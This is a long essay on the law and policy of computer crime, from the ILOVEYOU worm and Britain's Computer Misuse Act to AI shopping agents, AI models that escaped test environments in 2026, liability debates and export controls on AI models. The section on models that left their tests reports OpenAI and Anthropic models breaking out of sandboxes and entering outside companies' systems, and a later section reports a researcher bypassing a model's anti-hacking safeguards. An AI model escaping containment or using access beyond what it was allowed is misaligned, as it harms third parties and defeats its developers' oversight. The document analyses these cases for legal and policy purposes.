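On 4 May 2000 people around the world began to receive an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" and an attachment that looked like a love letter. Opening the attachment ran a program that overwrote files and mailed itself to everyone in the victim's address book. The program reached millions of computers within days. Estimates of the cost run to billions of dollars, but like the estimates of the 1980s they are weak, because nobody could count the machines or agree on what to include.

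Investigators traced the worm to Manila and to Onel de Guzman, a former computing student. The Philippines had no law against hacking or spreading a virus. Prosecutors tried to use a statute on credit cards and other access devices, along with ordinary property laws, but none of them fitted, so they dropped the case in August. The United States could not easily take over, because extradition required that the conduct be a crime in both countries. The Philippine legislature passed a law against hacking and viruses within six weeks of the outbreak, but the law did not cover what de Guzman had already done. Twenty years later he admitted to a journalist that he had written the worm, originally to steal passwords because he couldn't afford Internet access.

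American law would have covered the worm, but Philippine law did not, and that gap affected email users everywhere. Governments addressed such gaps with the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in 2001, which requires its members to criminalize hacking and damage to data and to help each other investigate these crimes. The Philippines joined in 2018.

### Five million emails

The wording of Britain's Computer Misuse Act left a gap. The 1990 act punished unauthorized modification of a computer's contents, but by the late 1990s attackers were doing damage by other means. In a denial-of-service attack, they send a machine so much traffic that it can't respond to anyone else, without entering it or deleting anything.

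The problem reached court after a teenager, David Lennon, sent about five million emails in early 2004 to an insurance company that had dismissed him. A judge threw out the case in 2005, reasoning that a mail server exists to receive mail, so the company had consented to each message and therefore to the modification. The High Court disagreed in May 2006. It compared the company to a householder who is happy for people to walk up the path and use the letterbox, but not to have it choked with rubbish. Lennon later pleaded guilty.

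A parliamentary group had asked for a specific offence in 2004. In November 2006 Parliament replaced "modification" with any unauthorized act by someone who intended to impair a computer or was reckless about doing so, and raised the maximum sentence to ten years. The High Court's ruling had already covered the plainest case, but whether the law covered an attack that relied on ordinary requests to a website remained arguable until the change took effect. In England that happened only in October 2008, so the gap, or the doubt about whether there was one, had lasted 18 years. Under the new wording, someone who released a worm like Morris's could face up to ten years for recklessness.

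The same 2006 act made it an offence to supply a hacking tool believing it was likely to be used in a crime. Security testers objected because they use the same tools as intruders. In 2015 Parliament added an offence of causing serious damage, punishable by up to life imprisonment if the attack endangers life or national security.

Britain's 1990 act has no good-faith exception, so researchers who look for flaws without the owner's permission rely on prosecutors' restraint. Security companies have campaigned for a statutory defence since 2020, and the Home Office began a review in 2021. In December 2025, 35 years after the act was passed, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was looking at how to create a defence for researchers who find and report weaknesses within set safeguards.

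### Who is visiting the shop?

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, such as finding a product, comparing prices and paying for it. Agents raise the question of who did the hacking, which courts had rarely needed to ask.

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to buy something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The browser then sends the resulting requests to Amazon.

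Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. Websites can often recognize a visiting program by a label it sends, but Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California statute in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off password-protected accounts. The judge thought the question was close but held that the customer's permission was not enough without Amazon's.

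The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026. Smith's opinion turned on "access", the other word that Congress had left undefined in 1986, and did not reach the question of authorization that had occupied courts for decades. *Van Buren* had described access as entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. The Assistant did the navigating, but it could not violate the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, because it is "a tool, not a person". The court held that the user, rather than Perplexity, had used the Assistant to access Amazon's computers.

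This last step is the least secure. The user sets the goal, but Perplexity's servers work out how to pursue it, and Amazon argued that a program that behaves like a human shopper is very different from a browser that fills in an address. The judges answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not "by themselves" amount to entry. In 2016, the same court had held a company called Power Ventures liable for sending messages through Facebook with users' consent after Facebook told it to stop. The judges distinguished that case by explaining that the court had assumed access without discussing it.

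The legal risk to Amazon's customers probably settled the matter. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, customers who asked it to shop for them might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding a federal crime. The court applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the defendant, and doubted that Congress had meant to expose shoppers to prosecution. EFF, whose description of the software the judges had quoted, welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct.

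Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon called the agent "uniquely reckless" when it asked the full court to reconsider. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues, since the ruling concerned only a temporary order.

The court stressed that its ruling is narrow. It left open whether a company that controlled its agent more closely might be the one gaining entry, and whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Wu thinks the ruling will quickly become outdated because agents increasingly run on their makers' servers and contact websites directly from there. The same purchase could therefore be lawful or criminal depending on which machine sent the request. Lawyers are already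 advising developers to keep routing agents' requests through the user's computer.

Wu proposes that courts ask whom the agent was acting for. An agent that does what its user asked would be presumed to have the user's permission to enter, wherever it runs. The presumption would fail if the company used the session for its own ends, such as collecting data for another product. The test comes from agency law, which has long distinguished an employee's work for an employer from acts for the employee's own purposes. Those with an interest in following the test can apply it more easily than outsiders can, because a website cannot see what the user asked for. Wu replies that the website can examine the requests it receives and obtain the rest of the evidence in a lawsuit.

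If the person using an AI agent counts as the visitor to a site, that person may also be the one who broke the site's rules. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, thought the panel had replaced a bad precedent with a better one. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published the article, asked what the ruling meant for Perplexity's customers, since Amazon can enforce its terms against them. He saw risks both in letting every site post rules that customers must research before each visit and in denying site owners a power they need against hostile traffic.

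### Models that left their tests

The agent in the shopping case did what its user wanted, unlike the models in an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of several models, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed except for one connection through another company's software. The models got out and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. By one account they took about 17,000 actions in under two days, and nobody at OpenAI had directed them. They seem to have been looking for the answers to the test.

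Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that its models had entered three outside organizations' systems during similar tests. The models had been told they had no Internet access, but a configuration error had left some of the environments connected. In its September assessment, "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", Anthropic counted four incidents and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

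If an employee had done this on purpose, it would have been an ordinary hacking case. The CFAA does not fit when a model does it, because the statute requires intentional access. OpenAI can be the "whoever" in the statute, since the term includes companies. Its position on access is weaker than Perplexity's because there was no separate user, and OpenAI chose the task and ran the models. But courts normally attribute criminal intent to a company because one of its employees had it. No employee intended to enter Hugging Face, and a model is not a legal person whose intent a court could attribute to its owner.

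In 1986 Congress limited the law to people who break in "intentionally", to protect employees who opened the wrong file by mistake. The same word now protects a company whose software breaks into another company by mistake. The drafters also expected accidental intruders to leave once they noticed the mistake, but that helps little when a company doesn't know its software has broken in. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not know it was responsible for the breach of Hugging Face until nearly a week later, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

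In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, see a way around the problem in the offence of intentionally entering a computer without authorization and "recklessly" causing damage. They argue that switching off a capable model's safeguards and leaving it a route to the outside world could count as reckless, and that victims could sue on the same theory. They cite the Morris case, in which the worm also spread without further direction from its author.

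The argument's weakness is that recklessness in that offence applies to the damage, and the entry must still be intentional. Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers and misjudged only what it would do there, whereas OpenAI's staff did not mean their models to enter anything outside the test. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that setting a model to attack simulated targets, knowing it might reach real ones, amounts to intending to enter the real ones. A court seems unlikely to accept that, given the rule of lenity.

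Proving intent could become easier as incidents accumulate. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory written five days before the Ninth Circuit's ruling, separates three situations. If a person tells an agent to break in, the agent is a tool and the person is guilty in the usual way. If a person gives a vague instruction to an agent known to be good at hacking, the outcome may depend on how foreseeable the break-in was. Courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the facts as though he knew them. If the agent does something nobody could have anticipated, intent is very hard to prove. The firm adds that ignored warnings or disabled safeguards would change the analysis. Since July 2026, no large AI developer can easily say that a model leaving its test environment was unforeseeable.

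In June, before the disclosures, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order created no new offence, and its wording fits a person who tells an AI to break in much better than a company whose model did so without being told.

British law has a similar gap. The access offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorized. The 2006 amendment covers recklessness about damage, but the accused must still have known that the act was unauthorized. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether there should be an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause this kind of harm.

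### The case for negligence

A negligence claim does not require intent. The victim has to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused it a loss as a result. On the public facts, the argument that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care is fairly strong. It had lowered the safeguards to see how well its models could hack, and it relied on a single piece of outside software to contain them. The Ninth Circuit left tort claims open in the Perplexity case. Under a recent California law, a company that developed or used an AI system generally can't avoid civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously.

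Reasonable care is hard to define. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, which applies however careful the defendant was, if they think AI is socially useful. Plaintiffs would have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and there are few settled norms for any of these. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better controls, as it did in computer security.

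The size of the loss also limits liability. The data taken from Hugging Face seems to have been fairly harmless, and American courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. A company that pays only for what went wrong this time has little reason to spend heavily on preventing something much worse. The 414s' break-in at Sloan-Kettering raised the same problem, since it did little damage but could have done much more.

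Two lawsuits try to get round this by asking for court orders instead of relying on damages. A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that it "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

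California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on 16 November with a suit that calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for behaviour that endangers the public. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants a judge to change how the company works and make it give up profits from the risky practices. He also accuses it of deceiving the public about safety and, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, of stonewalling state investigators. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has identified the same problem, and that it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

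A nuisance claim lets a court act on a danger before the worst has happened, which neither the CFAA nor negligence law does well. But it would also leave a judge to decide how an AI company should test its models, with no statute defining how much testing is enough.

### The case for new law

Some writers want liability that doesn't depend on fault. Porcaro would treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like using explosives, where a company must pay for the damage even if it took every precaution. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further and proposes treating anything an AI does as an act of the company that deployed it. Under that rule, OpenAI would be treated as having hacked Hugging Face. Where a law requires intent, a court would consider whether the AI had it.

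The post mainly argues that safety rules work best when the one party best able to prevent a harm pays for it regardless of fault, because a company that can escape liability by showing it was careful will invest in looking careful. The advice companies are getting offers some support for this. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording each decision about safeguards before making it, along with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it, since such a record can defeat a charge of recklessness. That is sensible legal advice, but a company could follow it fully without making its tests any safer.

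There are two serious objections to the rule. It would apply to anyone who deploys a model, so a shopkeeper whose booking agent misbehaved might be as liable as the laboratory that built it, although he could do much less to prevent the harm. It would also require courts to decide whether a model had intent, which specialists can't yet determine. Anthropic's models, for example, had been told that they were in a simulation and discounted signs that they weren't. A person who did that might be reckless, deluded or obedient, and the records of a model's reasoning may not show which description fits the model.

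Strict liability could also discourage companies from looking for intrusions, since they would have to pay for each one they found. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the three organizations it first identified had noticed nothing. Legislators could reduce this disincentive by lowering penalties for companies that disclose promptly, or by requiring companies to keep and review their records.

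An offence of reckless release would be narrower than no-fault liability and would fit the July incident better than the CFAA does. Its reach would depend on what counted as adequate containment for a model that can hack, and at the end of 2026 companies, courts and regulators had no agreed standard. If a legislature created the offence without setting a standard, prosecutors would have to work one out case by case, as they did with the meaning of "authorization".

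## How the warnings of the 1980s compare with later harm

Most warnings about computers in the 1980s came without a date or a number, but we can still ask whether the harm arrived, roughly when, and whether it took the form people feared.

Four of the warnings scored here date from 1983 to 1986. The others come from *Computers at Risk* (1991), a report by a committee of the National Research Council. The committee thought the country had been lucky, because nobody seemed to have made a systematic attempt to subvert a critical computer system. It expected that luck to run out soon, and warned that a future terrorist might "do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". It also complained that manufacturers had little reason to build secure products because customers rarely demanded them.

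| Warning | Source | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenage outsiders are the main danger | Press, 1983 | Outsiders now cause most breaches, but most belong to organized criminal groups | Wrong about teenagers |
| Insiders far outweigh outsiders, though networks may change that | Office of Technology Assessment, 1986 | Outsiders were behind 88 per cent of breaches in the newest count | Right on both points |
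| Tampering with medical records could kill | Senate Judiciary Committee, 1986 | A 2024 attack delayed a blood test and contributed to a death | Right about the danger, wrong about the method |
| Foreign nations exploit weak systems | NSDD-145, 1984 | By 1987 a hacker selling to the KGB had entered more than 30 computers | Right, and soon |
| Someone will attack critical systems | National Research Council, 1991 | Hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 | Right after 24 years |
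| Terrorists may do more damage with keyboards than with bombs | National Research Council, 1991 | No known terrorist attack by computer compares with a large bombing | Wrong so far |
| The market will not supply secure software | National Research Council, 1991 | Software flaws are now the most common way in | Right |

### Outsiders overtake insiders

In 1983 the magazines treated teenagers dialing in as the main threat to computers, while nearly every count of offenders found mostly employees. The best current figures on who breaks in come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. It covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025, counting as a breach any case in which someone unauthorized obtained data.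 Outsiders took part in 88 per cent of them and insiders in 12 per cent, down from 18 per cent a year earlier. Most of the outsiders belonged to organized criminal groups.

Young people still hack computers. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists three public notices from 23 July 2025 about "the Com", a loose online network with many teenage members, one of which covers the network's hackers. That month British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 on suspicion of attacking the retailers Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods. Marks & Spencer expected the attack on it to reduce its profit by about £300 million. If the police are right, a few young people did far more damage than the 414s, though young hackers remain a small part of computer crime.

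The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) made a much better forecast. In 1986 it said that outsiders might matter more because networks were growing, and it was right about both the change and its cause. Verizon has found outsiders ahead of insiders in all 19 editions of its study, so the change had happened by 2008 at the latest.

The two findings measure slightly different things. OTA's experts were thinking largely of employees who stole money by entering false data. A clerk who invents a welfare claim discloses no data, so Verizon would not count the theft as a breach. Verizon's figures therefore don't show whether clerks steal less than they used to.

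Verizon's figures suggest that dishonest employees cause few leaks. Many of the insiders in its data made mistakes, and it classed only about 3 per cent of all breaches as misuse of access. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that insiders were involved in 1 per cent of breaches in retail, 19 per cent in health care and 44 per cent in public administration, where staff handle a lot of correspondence and often send it to the wrong person. Verizon cautions that differences in industries' reporting requirements affect these comparisons.

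### A spy mistaken for a student

NSDD-145, President Reagan's 1984 directive on computer security, assumed that foreign nations were already exploiting weak American systems. Good public evidence came later, after a 75-cent accounting error at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in 1986 led Clifford Stoll to a West German hacker whose group was selling stolen information to the KGB.

In August 1986 the billing records for a computer at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California did not balance, because someone had added a user without a billing address. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who helped run the laboratory's computers, and his colleagues left the system open, printed everything the intruder typed and traced his calls. Over the next ten months they watched him attack about 450 computers and get into more than 30. Most of his targets belonged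 to the military or its contractors, though the laboratory itself did no classified work.

He used only known methods. He got into about 5 per cent of the machines by trying common account names, such as "guest" and "system", with standard passwords. Once inside, he used well-known flaws to gain a system manager's privileges. He searched the files for words such as "nuclear", "norad" and "kh-11", the name of an American spy satellite. He also looked for passwords that users had left in their files and email, which got him into other machines, including a Cray supercomputer.

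The trace led first to a defence contractor in Virginia, whose network let any user dial out by modem, and later to West Germany. The intruder's calls were too short for technicians to find his telephone, so the laboratory wrote fake files about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. He spent more than an hour reading them, which gave the technicians enough time to complete the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to the imaginary secretary named in the files and asked for classified information.

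Open Casebook's *The 1985 KGB Hack*, which gives the 75-cent figure, explains that the hacker was selling the Soviets what he took. In 1990 a West German court convicted the hacker, Markus Hess, and two associates and gave them suspended sentences.

The case supports the directive's claim about foreign states and shows how the popular picture of hackers could mislead. Some of the intruder's passwords were German, and signal delays pointed overseas, but Stoll admitted that these clues baffled the staff because they were sure he was a Berkeley student. Almost none of the other victims had noticed him. Several military bases had detected strangers on their telephone lines but had not traced them. A survey of financial losses, such as the ones Congress relied on, would have recorded a loss of only 75 cents.

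Governments now regularly break into computers. Verizon links them to close to 15 per cent of breaches, and espionage was a motive in 71 per cent of breaches at utilities. The officials who drafted NSDD-145 were worried about secrets and probably did not expect a government to break into computers for money. But the FBI says North Korea stole $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025.

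### The delayed blood test

In 1986 the Senate Judiciary Committee warned that the teenagers who broke into the Sloan-Kettering cancer centre could have changed patients' radiation doses. Health officials first publicly connected a death to a hospital cyberattack 38 years later, and the attackers in that case did not alter any dose.

On 3 June 2024 a criminal group called Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that analysed blood for hospitals in south-east London. The group used ransomware, a program that encrypts the victim's files so that the criminals can demand money for the key. The attack delayed the hospitals' test results. TechRadar's *Ransomware disruptions contributed to a patient death, NHS finds* relays reports that Qilin demanded $50 million, that Synnovis did not pay, and that the stolen data then appeared online.

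One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the disruption. The hospital trust investigated and found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. Claims Journal (2025) called it the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack caused or contributed to a death. In 2020, German prosecutors investigated the death of a woman whose ambulance was diverted from a Düsseldorf hospital disabled by ransomware, but they could not show that the delay killed her.

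"Contributed" is the right word for the London death because nobody can say whether a prompt test result would have saved the patient. Other deaths may have gone unrecognized for the same reason. Hospitals seldom have grounds to blame a death on one slow test, and the effect of hundreds of postponed appointments is even harder to trace.

The senators imagined a prankster or a malicious intruder changing a record. The attackers in London wanted money, and they only had to stop the hospitals from using their own information. The damage offence in the 1986 act fit this attack better than the senators' example did, because it also covered intruders who kept users out of a system. But it was much less useful against a foreign gang that police could not arrest.

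### Power cuts and unrepaired software

The National Research Council's warning about critical systems came true in December 2015, when hackers got into three Ukrainian electricity companies and switched off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. Western governments blamed Russia, which was in conflict with Ukraine. Terrorist groups, by contrast, have kept to bombs, guns and vehicles, perhaps because those are easier to use and more frightening.

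The committee's complaint about software best matches later harm. Verizon found that software flaws overtook stolen passwords in 2025 as the most common way in, with attackers exploiting them to begin 31 per cent of breaches. Organizations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those that criminals are known to be using, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. A similar delay let intruders into Livermore and Mitre in 1988, weeks after a repair was available.

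A buyer usually can't tell how secure a program is, and the manufacturer rarely pays when a customer is hacked, so neither has much reason to spend more on security. The anti-hacking laws punished only the intruder, so they did not change this.

### Cheap fraud and easy payment

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Victims reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024. The FBI attributes almost 85 per cent of these losses to fraud carried out using the Internet or other technology.

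| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion |
| Data breaches, ransomware, malware, SIM swaps and botnets combined | 10,153 | $0.52 billion |

The last row combines the crimes the FBI classes as cyber threats, which are closest to what people in 1983 called hacking. They make up about 1 per cent of complaints and 2.5 per cent of losses. The boundary between hacking and fraud is blurred, because in business email compromise the criminal may break into a company's email account or only imitate it before asking for a transfer. Even so, most of the money went to people who persuaded their victims to send it.

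The forecasters of the 1980s thought mainly about employees who fed false data into a machine and strangers who broke into one. They paid little attention to criminals who would use computers to reach millions of people at almost no cost per attempt, and who could therefore profit even if nearly everyone ignored them. Investment fraud involving cryptocurrency, the largest single source of loss in 2025, works more slowly. Criminals befriend the victim online, show fake profits on a fake trading site and charge invented taxes when the victim tries to withdraw the money. According to the FBI, organized groups in Southeast Asia run most of these schemes, using victims of human trafficking as forced labour.

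Extortion by software could not become widespread until criminals had a practical way to collect the money. In December 1989 about 20,000 people received a floppy disk in the post that claimed to offer information about AIDS. After a while it hid the names of the files on their computers and told them to send $189 to a post office box in Panama. The scheme was slow, and police soon arrested the American biologist behind it, Joseph Popp. By 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung had described how public-key encryption could make the damage from such a program impossible to undo without the criminal's help. American officials were still trying to limit encryption at the time because they feared messages they could not read, but they gave little thought to criminals using it to lock other people's files.

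Cryptocurrency solved the problem of collecting payment, since the criminal needs neither a bank nor a postal address and the victim usually can't reverse the transfer. In 2025, IC3 received 181,565 complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency, with losses of $11.4 billion, or 54 per cent of all reported losses. In the early 1980s, banks recovered on average nearly all the money they lost to wire fraud, which may be one reason few people worried about payment systems.

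A warning can also be right but premature. Donn Parker spoke of a hacking epidemic in 1983, but the evidence for one was far stronger after about 2000. A government that acts on the first description of a threat may write rules for the wrong people, as the White House did in 1986 when it told agencies to protect almost any unclassified information.

### Why nobody knows the total

Losses reported to IC3 rose about 1,170-fold, from $17.8 million in 2001 to about $21 billion in 2025. Complaints rose only about twentyfold, from 49,711, so the average reported loss went from roughly $360 to $20,699. Fraud has clearly grown, but some of the increase may come from victims of large frauds learning where to report them.

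The official figure for ransomware losses is certainly too low. IC3 received 3,611 complaints in 2025 with total losses of $32 million, or about $9,000 each. The FBI says that this total normally leaves out lost business, staff time, equipment and repairs, that some victims give no figure, and that reports made directly to its field offices are not counted. Verizon found that 31 per cent of ransomware victims paid, and that the median payment was $139,875. If IC3's complainants had paid at the same rate and the same median, the ransoms alone would have come to about $157 million, nearly five times the official loss. This is only a rough check, because the two groups of victims differ. But Qilin reportedly demanded $50 million from one London company, which is more than a year's reported ransomware losses in the United States.

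Surveys, by contrast, tend to overestimate losses. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, explains why. If a survey uses 1,000 people to represent 200 million adults, each person represents 200,000. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate, and nobody checks whether the claim is true.

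Errors in loss surveys also don't cancel out, because someone who lost nothing can invent a loss of any size, but nobody can report a loss below zero to balance it. Careful sampling doesn't fix this, because a few victims account for most of the losses and a survey may reach one of them or none. In one set of complaints to IC3, the average loss was $5,580 but the median was $575. Florêncio and Herley calculate that, under a standard model of unequal distributions, a gap that wide means 1 per cent of victims suffered 78 per cent of the losses.

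A couple of answers can greatly change a survey's estimate of losses. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission surveyed about 5,000 people about identity theft and threw out two replies, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the total. The Bar Association's 1984 survey had the same weakness, because five answers dominated its results.

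Differences in response rates also distort surveys. If half of all victims reply but only a tenth of everyone else does, the sample will have about five times too many victims, and a larger survey would repeat the error. Florêncio and Herley argue that when people who exaggerate or misremember outnumber a crime's victims, no sample size will give an accurate estimate.

AI makes the counting harder again. The FBI, which in 1983 kept no count of cases involving a computer, now labels complaints that refer to AI. It counted 22,364 of them in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 per cent of total losses. Because the label depends on what the complaint mentions, the count includes people who only suspect that a voice was fake and misses those who never realized it.

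### Did the laws reduce crime?

In 1986 the Senate Judiciary Committee expected criminal penalties to deter would-be computer criminals. The little evidence available at the time was not encouraging. According to OTA's *Computer Crime*, the 46 fraudsters in Richard Kusserow's study had typically either not thought about the consequences or considered the risk of getting caught minimal. Their view of the risk had some basis, since only about 2 per cent of the cases in the security consultant Robert Courtney's files ended in a conviction. But Kusserow interviewed only people who had committed the crime, so his study would have missed anyone the law had deterred.

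American states passed their computer crime laws at different times between 1978 and the late 1980s, so researchers might have had a better test of the laws' effect by comparing break-ins in states with and without one. But there was no reliable count of break-ins by state. National trends don't settle the question either, because crime rose along with the number of people and the amount of money online, and nobody can observe how much crime there would have been without the laws.

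Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up hundreds of computers for hackers to break into, some of which showed intruders a legal warning. The warning shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave at once or come back less often. The study did not test prosecution itself, so it shows only that some intruders pay attention to the possibility of being prosecuted.

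*Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) examined laws more directly, comparing denial-of-service attacks in more than 100 countries. Attacks fell by at least 11.8 per cent in countries that enforced the Convention on Cybercrime. The fall did not appear in countries that opted out of its provisions on international cooperation, and some attacks seem to have moved elsewhere. Countries choose when to join a treaty and may improve their security at the same time, so the convention may not explain the whole fall.

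Police operations seem to reduce computer crime more than court sentences do. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) studied websites that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a monthly fee. Widely reported court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks, and closing a single site reduced them briefly. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined arrests with the closure of many sites cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

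These results fit the wider research on crime, which finds that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Congress raised the maximum penalties several times but could do little to raise the odds of getting caught. The police need a statute before they can arrest anyone or ask another country for help, as the Philippines discovered in 2000. But a statute does little against people in a country that won't hand them over, and researchers believe many ransomware gangs operate from Russia. Qilin's ransomware was the second most common in complaints to the FBI in 2025, the year after the attack on Synnovis.

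## Export controls on AI models, 2025 and 2026

A government that can't arrest hackers abroad can still try to keep powerful tools from them. In 2025 and 2026 the United States twice applied export controls to AI models, under the Commerce Department rules that had covered civilian encryption since the end of 1996. The department dropped the first set before companies had to comply. The second set lasted 18 days, and for the first two weeks no customer, American or foreign, could use the two models it covered.

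### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export licences, published the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule dealt with advanced computer chips and capped how many could go to particular countries. It also put the weights of some AI models on the control list for the first time, under entry 4E091. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so sending them abroad amounts to exporting it.

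The entry covered only closed models, whose makers keep the weights private, and only if they had taken more than 10^26 calculations to train. BIS exempted closed models weaker than the best model with published weights, since foreigners could download the better one. The government had refused to consider that kind of argument when it wrote its encryption rules in 1996.

There were good reasons to leave published weights out, since nobody can contain a file once it is on the Internet and the export regulations already exempted most published information and software. The odd result was that a company might need a licence to send unpublished weights to a foreign customer but needed none to publish them for everyone, including foreign armies. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to restricting access to a factory whose blueprints are online.

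On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. BIS stopped enforcing the entry on weights. That spared companies a burden but removed the export rules' only test of which models were powerful enough to control, so officials had no published standard to apply when a particular model alarmed them a year later.

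### The letter to Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on new models. Ten days later Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5, which it had released to the public days earlier, or the more capable Mythos 5. The requirement applied even to foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

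Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because BIS uses it to inform one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that new rules normally require, and the government does not publish it. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used one to cut off every foreigner.

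Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. In the 1990s, export rules had left Americans with weak encryption because companies preferred to sell one version worldwide. In June 2026 an export rule again affected products that Americans were allowed to use, and this time they lost access entirely.

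### Three accounts of the danger

The alarm began with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable from helping hackers, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. Without those safeguards, the model could reportedly find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them.

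David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused. He said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Another report, based on a single source, suggested that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

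Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor software flaws. It said the government already knew of those flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Rozenshtein set out both positions in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) and thought the facts remained unclear.

More than 100 security specialists, led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, asked Lutnick to lift the order. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they accepted that the models could find flaws and write working attacks, but said other models could too. Their main worry was that defenders had lost a good tool while attackers kept theirs. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quoted Edgard Capdevielle, who runs a security company, as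 saying that policy binds defenders but not attackers. Some of the people making this case sell security products that use such models, but the argument does not depend on that.

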